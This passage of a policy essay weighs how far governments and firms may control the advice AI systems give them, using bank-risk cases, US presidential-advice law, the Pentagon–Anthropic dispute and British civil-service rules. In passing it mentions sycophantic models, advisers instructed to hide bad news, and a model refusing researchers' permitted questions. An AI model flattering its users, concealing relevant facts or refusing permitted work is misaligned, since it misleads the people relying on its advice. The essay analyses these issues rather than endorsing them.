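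The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world, goes further. Under its 2015 principles, a bank should remove a risk officer only with the board's prior approval, and should discuss the reasons with its supervisor. European Union law also requires the board's prior approval.

The $100 billion rule was still in force in 2026. A company stops being covered only after its assets stay below that level for four consecutive quarters, according to the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. But regulators may narrow other US protections. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has separate guidelines that give the board or its risk committee the final say over hiring, paying and removing the head of risk. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed to raise the threshold for these guidelines from $50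 billion to $700 billion, while keeping the power to include smaller banks that are highly complex or unusually risky. PolicyRisk's *Bank Rules Loosen Up* reports that the change would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to 8. Mendez (2025) reports in *OCC OKs Heightened Standards For Large Insured National Banks* that the OCC wants to concentrate on the banks that pose the greatest risk to the system.

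All these rules protect the risk officer mainly from the chief executive. A board that doesn't want to hear about risk can still ignore the officer's warnings or appoint someone unlikely to give any.

### Whether stronger risk officers reduce risk

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk departments of more than 70 large US bank holding companies. A company scored higher if, for example, its risk officer was a senior executive with high pay relative to the chief executive's, and if its risk committee met often. Companies that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better share returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower exposure to extreme losses in the next.

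Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) studied risk officers' reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*. US banks whose risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive had higher share returns and returns on equity during the crisis. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

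Neither study shows that the risk officers caused the difference, because cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and take fewer risks. Suppose that half of all banks are cautious and have a 2% chance of serious trouble, while the other half are reckless and have a 10% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the reckless ones appoint a strong risk officer, and that these officers have no effect on risk. Banks with a strong officer will then get into trouble 3.6% of the time, and banks without one 8.4% of the time. Ellul and Yerramilli used statistical methods meant to deal with this problem, but a board that becomes more cautious may strengthen the risk officer and cut risk at the same time. On this evidence, independent risk officers probably help, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

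### Silicon Valley Bank changes an assumption

Banks also take advice from quantitative models, and managers can change a model more easily than they can dismiss an officer. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. One of its models estimated how far a rate rise would reduce the bank's economic value, meaning the present value of its assets minus that of its debts. The bank's policy allowed an estimated fall of at most 10% for a rise of one percentage point, according to a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) court filing described in bankregblog's *FDIC Lays Out a Case Against Former SVB Officers and Directors*. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of SVB's failure found that the bank had breached its long-term limits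 on and off since 2017.

The model's result depended heavily on how long depositors were assumed to leave their money in the bank. Cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when rates rise, because replacing them would cost more, and this gain offsets some of the loss on bonds. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets and $90 billion in deposits, so its economic value is $10 billion. A rise in rates cuts the value of the assets by 6%, or $6 billion. If the same rise is assumed to cut the present value of the deposits by 5%, or $4.5 billion, the bank loses $1.5 billion, which is 15% of its value and over a 10% limit. If depositors are assumed to stay longer, so that the cut is 6%, or $5.4 billion, the bank loses $0.6 billion, which is 6% of its value and within the limit.

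SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022. The FDIC says the bank raised the assumed maximum time deposits would stay from 5.5 years to 12 at the finance chief's insistence, and that nobody on the responsible committees objected. A January report to the risk committee had openly proposed "managing EVE sensitivity through deposit modeling" (EVE is the bank's economic value). The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* called the change poorly supported, because many of the deposits were new and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. The model now showed less risk, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet". SVB returned within its risk limits only briefly, and during 2022 it also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates.

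In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Together this was about 85% of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank that morning. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC's estimate of the cost to its insurance fund started at $20 billion, fell to $16.1 billion, and had risen to $23 billion by December 2024. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that officers had breached their duties by mismanaging interest-rate risk and removing hedges, according to ArentFox Schiff, the FDIC's lawyers. *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim* (Archer, 2026) reports that the investment strategy had cost the bank more than $5 billion.

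The rules on risk officers did little to prevent any of this. SVB's risk officer left in April 2022, the month of the change, after the bank and its supervisors had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for so large a bank. The post stayed empty until December. Supervisors could have cited SVB for breaking the rule requiring a qualified officer, but held back because the bank was looking for one. A better officer might have objected to the new assumption, but the law protected the officer's position rather than the model. An owner who rewrites an AI adviser's instructions does much the same as SVB's managers did, and can do it without leaving a post vacant for others to notice.

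SVB is weaker evidence that protecting the model would have saved the bank. The unaltered model had shown breaches for years. The board's risk committee knew of them and government examiners saw them in 2020, 2021 and 2022, though the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew. Michelle Bowman, who oversees supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in October 2026 that SVB had received 54 formal findings since 2019 and that none addressed its core financial risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. Her criticism is a little harsh, since examiners issued a finding in November 2022 that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, but that was only four months before the bank failed.

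Officials still disagree about why supervisors were slow. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules that followed a 2018 law. *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (NBC Palm Springs, 2026) reports that a later review by the consultancy Starling instead blamed a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Starling review of rewriting history. Both reviews agree that supervisors had the information and did not act on it quickly, so a protected warning would have achieved little at SVB unless it had reached somebody willing to act.

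### JPMorgan halves its measured risk

In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was making huge bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, measured the danger by value at risk, the loss a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. The office went over its limit in January and adopted a new model at the end of the month. Its value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). This ended the breach and left room for bigger bets.

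GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own inquiry blamed operational errors in the new model for masking the danger. Staff had copied data between spreadsheets by hand. One formula divided the change in a price by the sum of the old and new values rather than by their average, which made market swings look about half as large as they were. The bank went back to the old model in May. It lost at least $6.2 billion, and the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that a Senate inquiry accused the bank of trying to hide the losses from regulators and the public.

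Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) doubted that the change was an innocent mistake, and suspected that the bank adopted the model to take bigger risks. But the mistake could have done the same damage without bad intent. A formula that doubled the measured risk would have stopped trades, and annoyed traders would have found the error within days. Nobody had the same reason to look for an error that halved it. An AI adviser's owner is likely to check its advice in the same lopsided way, correcting the faults that produce unwelcome answers and leaving the others.

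The bank had another warning in February, when a separate risk gauge projected a loss of $6.3 billion, very close to the final figure, but a key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators*. As at SVB, the warning reached somebody who could have acted on it.

The loss did not spread, because JPMorgan was big enough to absorb it and still made a profit of about $21 billion that year. JPMorgan's failure would do far more damage than SVB's did, but most of JPMorgan's decisions, including some terrible ones, could not cause it to fail. Systemic importance therefore supports protecting advice about decisions that could bring an important institution down, rather than everything its advisers tell it.

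### Ten firms with one adviser

SVB and JPMorgan each changed one of their own models, so neither change made another bank's model worse. An AI adviser can serve many institutions, so a flaw in it can mislead all of them on the same day.

Suppose ten banks face the same danger, and each uses a separate adviser that misses it 5% of the time. If the advisers err independently, all ten banks will miss the danger about once in 10 trillion cases (0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³), but if they share one such adviser, all ten will miss it 5% of the time. An average of 0.5 banks miss the danger in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would see no difference.

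The difference matters because healthy banks can lend to a troubled one, or buy it, while ten troubled banks can't help each other. Suppose each missed warning costs $5 billion, but the total is $500 billion if all ten banks miss it together. The average cost is then $2.5 billion with separate advisers and $25 billion with a shared one. To bring that down to $2.5 billion, the shared adviser would have to miss the warning only 0.5% of the time, a tenth as often as each separate adviser.

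Real advisers fall between these extremes. Banks that buy from different suppliers may still get similar mistakes, because the suppliers train their models on much of the same text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If this pattern holds for advice on bank risk, better models will make each bank safer but also make the banks' remaining mistakes more likely to coincide.

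Sharing a model also changes who can damage candor. A bank that tunes its own copy harms mainly its own advice, while a supplier that retrains the common model changes the advice to every customer at once, as OpenAI did by accident when it made GPT-4o sycophantic. But one repair can also reach every customer, and a regulator would have one model to test instead of ten.

Even candid advice can do damage when many institutions act on it together. An adviser may be right to tell one bank to sell its long-term bonds before rates rise. If it tells ten large banks the same thing on the same morning, their sales may push the price down and cause the losses they wanted to avoid. Depositors can cause similar harm by withdrawing together. SVB's customers belonged to a close network of technology companies and investors, and many of them withdrew at once. Leaving early was sensible for each depositor,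 but their combined withdrawals caused the bank to fail. Protecting candor can't solve this problem, and an honest adviser that millions of depositors consult could even make runs faster.

### Size, importance and dominance

SVB's size was a poor predictor of the danger its failure posed. It had about $212 billion in assets when it failed, less than a tenth of what JPMorgan had in 2012. It was not one of the eight US banks that regulators treat as globally systemically important, and it had faced lighter rules than they did. But the government feared that its failure would cause runs at other banks. It closed a second bank, Signature, the same weekend and protected all depositors at both. Michael Barr, who led the Federal Reserve's review, admitted that contagion from SVB had posed systemic consequences that the Fed's framework had not accounted for, according to San Jose Inside's *Fed Slams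 Its Own Oversight of Silicon Valley Bank*. Other banks also held large uninsured deposits and bonds that had lost value, so their depositors had reason to think they might be next.

Market dominance is also distinct from systemic importance. A company that sells 90% of a country's greeting cards is dominant, but if it went bankrupt, people would manage until other companies printed more. A medium-sized company that settles payments between banks might have several rivals, yet its failure at the wrong time could stop payrolls across the country. SVB was a mixed case, because it banked nearly half of venture-backed US technology and life-science companies but held only about 1% of the country's bank assets.

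Lawmakers have drawn the line in several ways.

| Law | Whom it covers | What the threshold tracks |
|---|---|---|
| US rules on bank risk committees | Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, with stricter rules from $100 billion | Size |
| US Dodd-Frank Act, for financial companies other than banks | Companies that a council of regulators votes to designate | Threat to financial stability |
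| EU Digital Markets Act | Usually platforms with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, whose owner has €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion | Market power |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large AI models, with the strictest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer's resources |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Technology suppliers that regulators name as critical to finance | Dependence on a supplier |

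Fixed numerical thresholds are predictable and hard to bend for favored firms, but they miss cases like Silicon Valley Bank. Designating firms by judgment can track the actual risk, but it invites disputes. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated four companies, including the insurers AIG and MetLife. A court overturned MetLife's designation in 2016, and the council had released the other three by 2018. In Senate testimony on the bank failures of spring 2023, the economist Paul Kupiec said that the Dodd-Frank Act never defines systemic risk, which in his view has made the council a political tool (Kupiec 2023).

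The European thresholds for digital platforms identify companies that others can't easily avoid, which makes them useful for rules on fair treatment but a poor guide to what would happen if one of those companies failed. California's revenue threshold is meant to identify developers that can afford to comply and whose models may be dangerous in themselves. A small developer would fall below it even if nine of a country's ten largest banks used its model to manage their interest-rate risk.

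The EU's law on technology suppliers comes closest to what the shared-adviser problem requires. Regulators consider how many financial institutions rely on a supplier, how important those institutions are, and how easily they could switch. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including large cloud companies. Under a similar test for AI advisers, regulators would count how many important institutions use the same underlying model for the same kind of decision. The model's supplier may not know the number, because customers often use a model through other companies' products, so regulators would have to ask the institutions.

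Governments would meet any sensible test of systemic importance, though none of these laws designates them. A finance minister who defaults on the national debt can ruin the banks, pensioners and foreign governments that hold it. People abroad therefore have an interest in the advice the minister receives but, as with a decision to go to war, they cannot vote to protect that interest.

### Whether designation invites rescue

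Calling a firm systemically important may lead investors to expect a government rescue. They then lend to it at lower rates and watch it less closely, so the firm can take bigger risks. The firm also expects to bear less of any loss, so a candid warning has less effect on its decisions. If a rule protecting candor created this expectation of rescue, it could do more harm than the advice prevents.

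SVB's failure suggests that the expectation of public support comes mostly from the danger a bank's failure would pose. SVB was not on the list of the most important banks, but the government still protected its depositors in full because officials feared what would happen otherwise. It did not save the shareholders or managers. The bank's former parent company argued in court that the rescue also covered its own deposits, but American Banker's *FDIC won’t have to return $1.71 billion to SVB creditors* reports that a judge let the FDIC keep the money. MetLife's lawsuit suggests the same, since a company that expected designation to bring valuable public support would have had less reason to fight it.

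The objection still has some force for an AI supplier or a technology company that no government has rescued. Investors might reasonably read a first official list of indispensable AI advisers as a list of companies too important to fail. Lawmakers could weaken that signal by attaching the duty to a kind of decision, such as how a large bank manages its interest-rate risk, instead of naming suppliers.

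### A required adviser as a common point of failure

A government that wanted candid advice might approve one AI adviser and require every important institution to use it. Institutions that would otherwise have used different advisers would then all be exposed to the same faults. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. A faulty update to a required adviser could be worse in one respect, because bad advice is harder to notice than a crashed computer.

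A rule could instead let each institution choose its adviser, provided the adviser passes a test of candor. This preserves more variety, but suppliers will train their models to pass the test, and the models will come to share any flaw the test doesn't detect. The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem with its stress tests, which estimate how large banks would fare in a severe recession. In 2019 it declined to publish its models in full, partly because banks might copy them and all miss the same risks, which it called a "model monoculture". In 2025 it proposed to publish them because banks had complained that they could not challenge a secret standard.

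Owner control has an unexpected advantage, because banks that choose their own documents, instructions and suppliers will make different mistakes. A law that froze every adviser in its approved form would remove much of that variety and prevent owners from fixing errors. The argument from systemic importance therefore supports a narrow limit on owner control. That limit would have stopped SVB from changing an assumption to hide a breach, but left it free to build a better model. It is difficult to tell these two kinds of change apart, because SVB had a consultant's study to support its change.

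## Weighing a government's claim to choose and control its advisers

The public's claim to candor is strongest for decisions such as going to war, but those are also the decisions on which leaders have the best reasons to choose their own advisers. A leader who will be held responsible for a war needs advice from a source they trust, and no law can create that trust. A leader who has to use somebody else's adviser can also blame that adviser when the war goes badly, which weakens accountability. And a legislature controlled by the other party could use rules about an adviser's sources to put its own arguments in front of the president every day.

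Leaders can also avoid an adviser they dislike. Suppose the official AI adviser warns against 80% of bad plans, but the president's staff would tone it down to 40% if a law didn't stop them. If the president finds the protected adviser tiresome and takes some plans to friends who never object, the law helps only if the official adviser still gets more than half of the bad plans. The president will probably take favorite plans to the friends, and those plans need criticism most.

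These are good reasons to let leaders choose their advisers, but weaker reasons to let them change what an adviser tells them. American lawyers have mostly argued about the freedom to choose advisers.

### The freedom to seek advice

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), part of the US Justice Department, writes legal opinions that the rest of the executive branch normally follows. In 2026 the White House counsel asked it whether executive privilege, the president's right to withhold sensitive information, covers conversations with people outside the executive branch. *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), the OLC's August 10 reply, concludes that the privilege can apply if a conversation relates to an official decision, involves the president or the president's direct advisers, and is confidential. The privilege does not cover private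 business or anything the president has revealed on social media.

OLC argues that outsiders may need secrecy even more than officials do. The public already associates officials with the president's policies, but a banker or professor might stay silent to avoid being linked to an unpopular idea. OLC also argues more broadly that a president "must have the freedom to seek out whom he wishes for advice". It cites a long history of outside advisers, including Andrew Jackson's "Kitchen Cabinet" of friends and the professors who advised Franklin Roosevelt.

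Critics writing in the newsletter Executive Functions accept the history but say it has no bearing on whether the conversations are privileged. OLC writes that courts have recognized the privilege for private advisers, which the critics call misleading because no court has done so. They suspect that the White House wanted the opinion for a lawsuit in which Trump's personal lawyer had received subpoenas, and for investigations that Democrats planned if they won a chamber of Congress. They also expect judges to ignore it, because the administration hires senior lawyers for loyalty and has removed or sidelined some who disagreed. If they are right, the president's control over his legal advisers has made their advice less useful to him in court, since a judge has little reason to trust lawyers who could not safely have given the opposite answer.

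The opinion does not mention AI, and its examples support less control over an AI adviser than they might seem to. When the Treasury ran short of gold in 1895, President Grover Cleveland invited the banker J.P. Morgan to the White House. Morgan complained about how Treasury officials had treated him, then suggested that the government buy gold with bonds. Cleveland could have sent Morgan home, but he had no way to alter how Morgan thought. The same is true of every adviser in OLC's history. That tradition supports a president's freedom to pick an AI adviser, and a president would keep that freedom under a ban on making the adviser hide bad news.

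### Advisory committees and senior officials

Congress has regulated outside advice since 1972, when it passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The act covers groups that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice, unless every member is a federal employee. Such a group needs a charter, members with a fair balance of views, and meetings that are usually open to the public. The act also calls for safeguards to stop whoever appoints the group from inappropriately influencing its advice. FACA is the closest American law comes to overriding the government's claim to choose and control its advisers, but it is weak because some judges have found the balance requirement too vague to enforce.

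Courts have avoided deciding how far FACA can apply to the president. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), two groups sought access to an American Bar Association committee that rated possible judges for the Justice Department. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the act to cover the committee, partly because a broader reading would have raised serious constitutional doubts. Three justices thought the act did cover the committee, and that applying it there unconstitutionally interfered with the president's power to nominate judges.

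In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), doctors sought access to a task force on health care that Hillary Clinton chaired. A federal appeals court treated the First Lady as a government employee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which meant that the task force had no outside members and the act did not apply. The court warned that a law interfering with a president's ability to get advice directly from a group of private citizens would raise constitutional concerns.

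Both cases were about outsiders who wanted to observe the advice, so neither court had to decide whether Congress can stop a president's staff from corrupting it. Even OLC concluded in 1974 that executive privilege would probably not invalidate the regulation of presidential committees, though it might limit some requirements, such as open meetings.

Congress has found it easier to add advice than to restrict it. Under the Goldwater–Nichols Act of 1986, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the president's principal military adviser. If another member of the Joint Chiefs submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it to the president with his own. The president can ignore both opinions. He can also dismiss the chairman, as Trump did in February 2025.

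Congress was less successful when it tried to remove advisers. In 2011 it barred spending on four White House advisory posts. Barack Obama signed the bill but said he would not interpret the ban as limiting his authority to obtain advice.

Presidents have the most control over dismissal. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect any senior adviser's job, and the protection of career staff is in dispute. These rulings concern officeholders, not software, so they don't directly prevent Congress from limiting changes to an AI adviser.

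### The president's papers

Records law binds the president as well as the advisers. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the United States owns a president's official papers, and the president must document decisions and preserve the records. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the whole act unconstitutional and concluded that Trump "need not further comply", according to Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act*. KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reports that government lawyers also argued that keeping so many records could discourage advisers from speaking honestly to the president.

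Judge John Bates disagreed, and on May 20 he ordered most White House staff to obey the act, which he found "likely constitutional", according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. He reasoned that Congress may treat presidential papers as federal property, and that the act makes the executive branch more accountable and efficient. An appeals court heard the case on October 16. The judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his papers would end, Foretek (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

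The argument that advisers need confidentiality to be honest is weak. Nixon made a similar argument to the Supreme Court in 1977, and the Court still upheld a law that gave the government custody of his papers. The Presidential Records Act also lets a departing president keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years, and most of the advisers will have moved on by then.

Bates's order might not cover a president's own use of AI, however. Bates found a substantial risk that the White House was no longer keeping records made on personal devices, records the president creates himself and records he discards. But courts generally may not order a president to perform official duties, so the order leaves out Trump and Vice President JD Vance. IBTimes UK's *Is the Presidential Records Act Unconstitutional?* notes that aides must keep the president's records once he forwards them. If Trump put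 his questions about Maduro to Grok on his own phone and forwarded nothing, the order would not protect the conversation.

### What happens when staff no longer stand in the way

Presidents have never had as much control in practice as the law gives them. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, once in office, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen". In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI could change this. A White House could train a model, which he calls TrumpGPT, on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and then check every memo in government against the president's likely opinion. Rozenshtein suggests that the friction this would remove, including expert dissent and professional independence, may be "a feature, not a bug", because it protects the country from tyranny.

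His argument is mainly about power, but the same system would also damage candor. If a model corrects each memo to match the president's views before it reaches him, the president will be reading his own opinions. Prendergast's yes-men needed a reason to guess what the boss thought, whereas this software would change every official's memos, including those of officials who wanted to disagree.

In Goldsmith and Rozenshtein's *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith doubts that a model could reliably predict a president's wishes. He asks if it would have correctly predicted whether Trump wanted a second strike on a boat that US forces had already hit near Venezuela. Rozenshtein concedes that AI would help least in such prominent cases, partly because Trump's preferences are unstable. He claims only that it would do better than current arrangements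 across thousands of minor decisions. Goldsmith also points out that presidents learn new facts from debate between agencies, and that a model trained on what the president already thinks could not replace that debate.

Several legal scholars add in Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that, unless the law requires otherwise, governments will have AI systems built to obey and keep secrets. Such systems would not refuse unlawful orders or leak them to the press.

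In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, the Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) expects the larger change to come from information moving up to the president. He describes a single system that the president would consult directly, connected to specialized agents for each department or for tasks such as legal analysis and finding weaknesses in a plan. Keeping the agents separate would stop one agent's invented facts from reaching the others and make mistakes easier to trace. He considers such a system inevitable and warns that sycophancy could turn it into a dangerous echo chamber.

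Few current rules would limit the system, because most federal rules on AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not obey. DiNapoli finds some limits. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, restricts the data the system could use. The Constitution may also forbid a president to hand over certain decisions, such as whether to sign a bill. Congress could refuse to fund the system unless it stored enough prompts, answers and logs to satisfy the Records Act. DiNapoli also asks whether FACA would apply to a "virtual advisory committee". It probably would not, because Congress wrote the act for groups of people.

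The condition on funding is the most promising of these limits because a president who accepts it can still ask anything and ignore every answer. It should therefore meet less constitutional resistance than the 2011 ban on advisers did, although the scholars in Lawfare treat the outer limits of Congress's power over AI purchases as an open question. One practical weakness is that a president who dislikes the condition can use a free chatbot instead.

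### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, has tested how much control a government can demand as a customer. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms had always prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible.

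Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that other vendors would never have a veto over his department. He threatened either to exclude Anthropic or to use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. In late February and early March 2026, he and Trump designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

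Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. Without questioning the company's motives, it held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious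 intent.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands in the meantime. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

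Neither court doubted that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Lin described it as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". A government can therefore insist on full control as a condition of purchase, and a supplier can refuse to sell. The courts have not settled how far the government may punish a supplier that refuses.

The Pentagon's best argument is that it needs reliable models, because people could die if a model declines a task in the middle of a battle. The appeals court had some evidence for this worry. Claude had refused some researchers' questions at a health agency, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for a conservative policy institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vendor on which military missions depend should not keep control over lawful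 uses. This is a serious case for obedience in weapons and operations, but it doesn't extend to advice, because a model can carry out every lawful order and still report how many civilians an attack will probably kill.

The ruling could nevertheless make it riskier for suppliers to protect candor themselves. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The same is true of most suppliers. If a supplier trained its models to reject instructions to hide bad news, a department could call this a supply chain risk, however good the supplier's motive. A department would find it harder to object to a safeguard that Congress had required.

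Suppliers also cannot see how their models are used after delivery. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. A supplier in that position would not know whether officials had instructed its model to flatter a general.

### Ministers and civil servants in Britain

British law gives ministers advisers whose opinions they are not supposed to control. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires civil servants to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and to serve the elected government whatever its politics. Under the Civil Service Code, which the act requires, civil servants must not "ignore inconvenient facts or relevant considerations when providing advice", or obstruct a policy once ministers have decided on it.

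Ministers can also appoint special advisers, whom the act exempts from the duties of objectivity and impartiality. A minister therefore has both a freely chosen adviser and one with a legal duty to be candid. This arrangement answers much of the case for control. It would be cheaper with AI, since running a second model costs far less than employing a second set of officials. A minister could shape one AI adviser at will and leave the other alone. Even if the minister never read the protected adviser's answers, they would be on file.

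Ministers have avoided their protected advisers before. In September 2022 Liz Truss's new government dismissed the Treasury's most senior official. About two weeks later it announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's independent fiscal forecaster. Government bond prices fell sharply, and Truss announced her resignation the following month. In 2024 Parliament required the Treasury to ask the forecaster for an assessment before announcing major tax or spending measures, except in emergencies, though ministers may still disregard the assessment.

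Parliament can pass such laws because nothing in the British constitution reserves advice to the executive. But the government usually commands a majority in Parliament, so it rarely has to accept a limit it doesn't want. In the United States, as Rozenshtein points out, a president can veto a limit, interpret it narrowly or use secrecy to avoid oversight. Both countries have passed limits after a scandal, when a new government wanted to distance itself from the old one. Limits are also easier to pass if they take effect later. Jimmy Carter signed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, but it applied only to presidential terms that began in 1981 or later.

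### Which powers a legislature could limit

A legislature's freedom to act depends on which power it wants to limit and who receives the advice. The table gives the most likely legal position in the United States, though no court has ruled on any of these limits for an AI adviser.

| Owner's power | The president's own adviser | Advisers in departments and agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | Congress can probably require it | Congress can require it |
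| Testing | Congress could make it a condition of funding | Congress can require it |
| Giving instructions | Congress could probably stop staff from hiding facts from the president, but not limit the president's own instructions | Congress could ban instructions to conceal relevant facts |
| Training and choosing data | Congress could attach modest conditions to funding | Congress could set standards for purchases |
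| Setting the task | The president decides what to ask | Congress could require advice on certain subjects before certain decisions |
| Switching off and replacing | The president decides | Congress could require notice and reasons |

Departments are easier to regulate because Congress creates them and has long told them how to make decisions. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The Supreme Court explained in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". A similar rule could require a department's AI adviser to report the main expected harms of a decision and leave the decision to the department. The environmental act does not apply to the president personally, and a rule about AI advice might have to exempt the president too.

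State legislatures may have more freedom than Congress to restrict how an executive chooses and controls advisers, because the federal Constitution's grant of power to the president does not protect state officials. Each state's constitution determines how far its legislature can restrict the governor.

Some rules would even strengthen a president's control. Suppose a chief of staff, without the president's knowledge, instructs the president's AI adviser to leave out reports of unrest among the troops. The president may never discover this. A law that forbids staff to give such instructions without the president's written approval would protect the president's choice of what to hear. Anyone who believes that the president should control the executive branch has reason to support it. If the president does approve the instruction, voters may eventually learn from the written record that the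 president agreed not to receive the reports.

A government's claim to control its advisers is strongest when a president must decide within minutes whether to use force. Requiring the president to consult a particular adviser, or wait for its answer, could lead to deaths, and Congress probably could not impose such a rule. The claim is much weaker months earlier, when officials are buying and testing the adviser, and years later, when investigators ask what it told the president.

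## Weighing a firm's claim to control its own adviser

Unlike a government, which spends public money on its AI adviser, a company buys one with its owners' money and for their purposes. Most people accept that a company may instruct its employees, change its software and keep its plans to itself. It seems to follow that the company may also decide what its adviser tells it.

### Property and contract

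A device's owner does not always have the right to silence its warnings. In January 1987 a Conrail freight crew ran past signals near Chase, Maryland, into the path of an Amtrak train, and 16 people died. Investigators found that someone had used tape to muffle the warning whistle in the freight locomotive's cab. The next year Congress made it illegal to tamper with such devices. The railroad owned the whistle, which warned only its own crew, much as an AI adviser warns only the company that runs it, but passengers on another company's train depended on the whistle.

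Few AI advisers resemble that whistle, which gave one warning with an obvious meaning. A company's adviser may comment on many subjects, including pensions and paint colors. The firm's property claim is therefore weak only where outsiders depend on a specific kind of warning.

Freedom of contract is a better argument, because people who depend on a company's candor can often bargain for it. The economist George Benston (1969) found that outside accountants audited 82% of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, years before federal law required audits. Investors wanted audited accounts, and companies had reason to please them. Lenders and insurers could likewise insist that a company not tamper with its AI adviser. But bargaining protects only people who know about a risk and have something the company wants. DuPont's neighbors had no contract with DuPont and did not know that C8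 was in their water.

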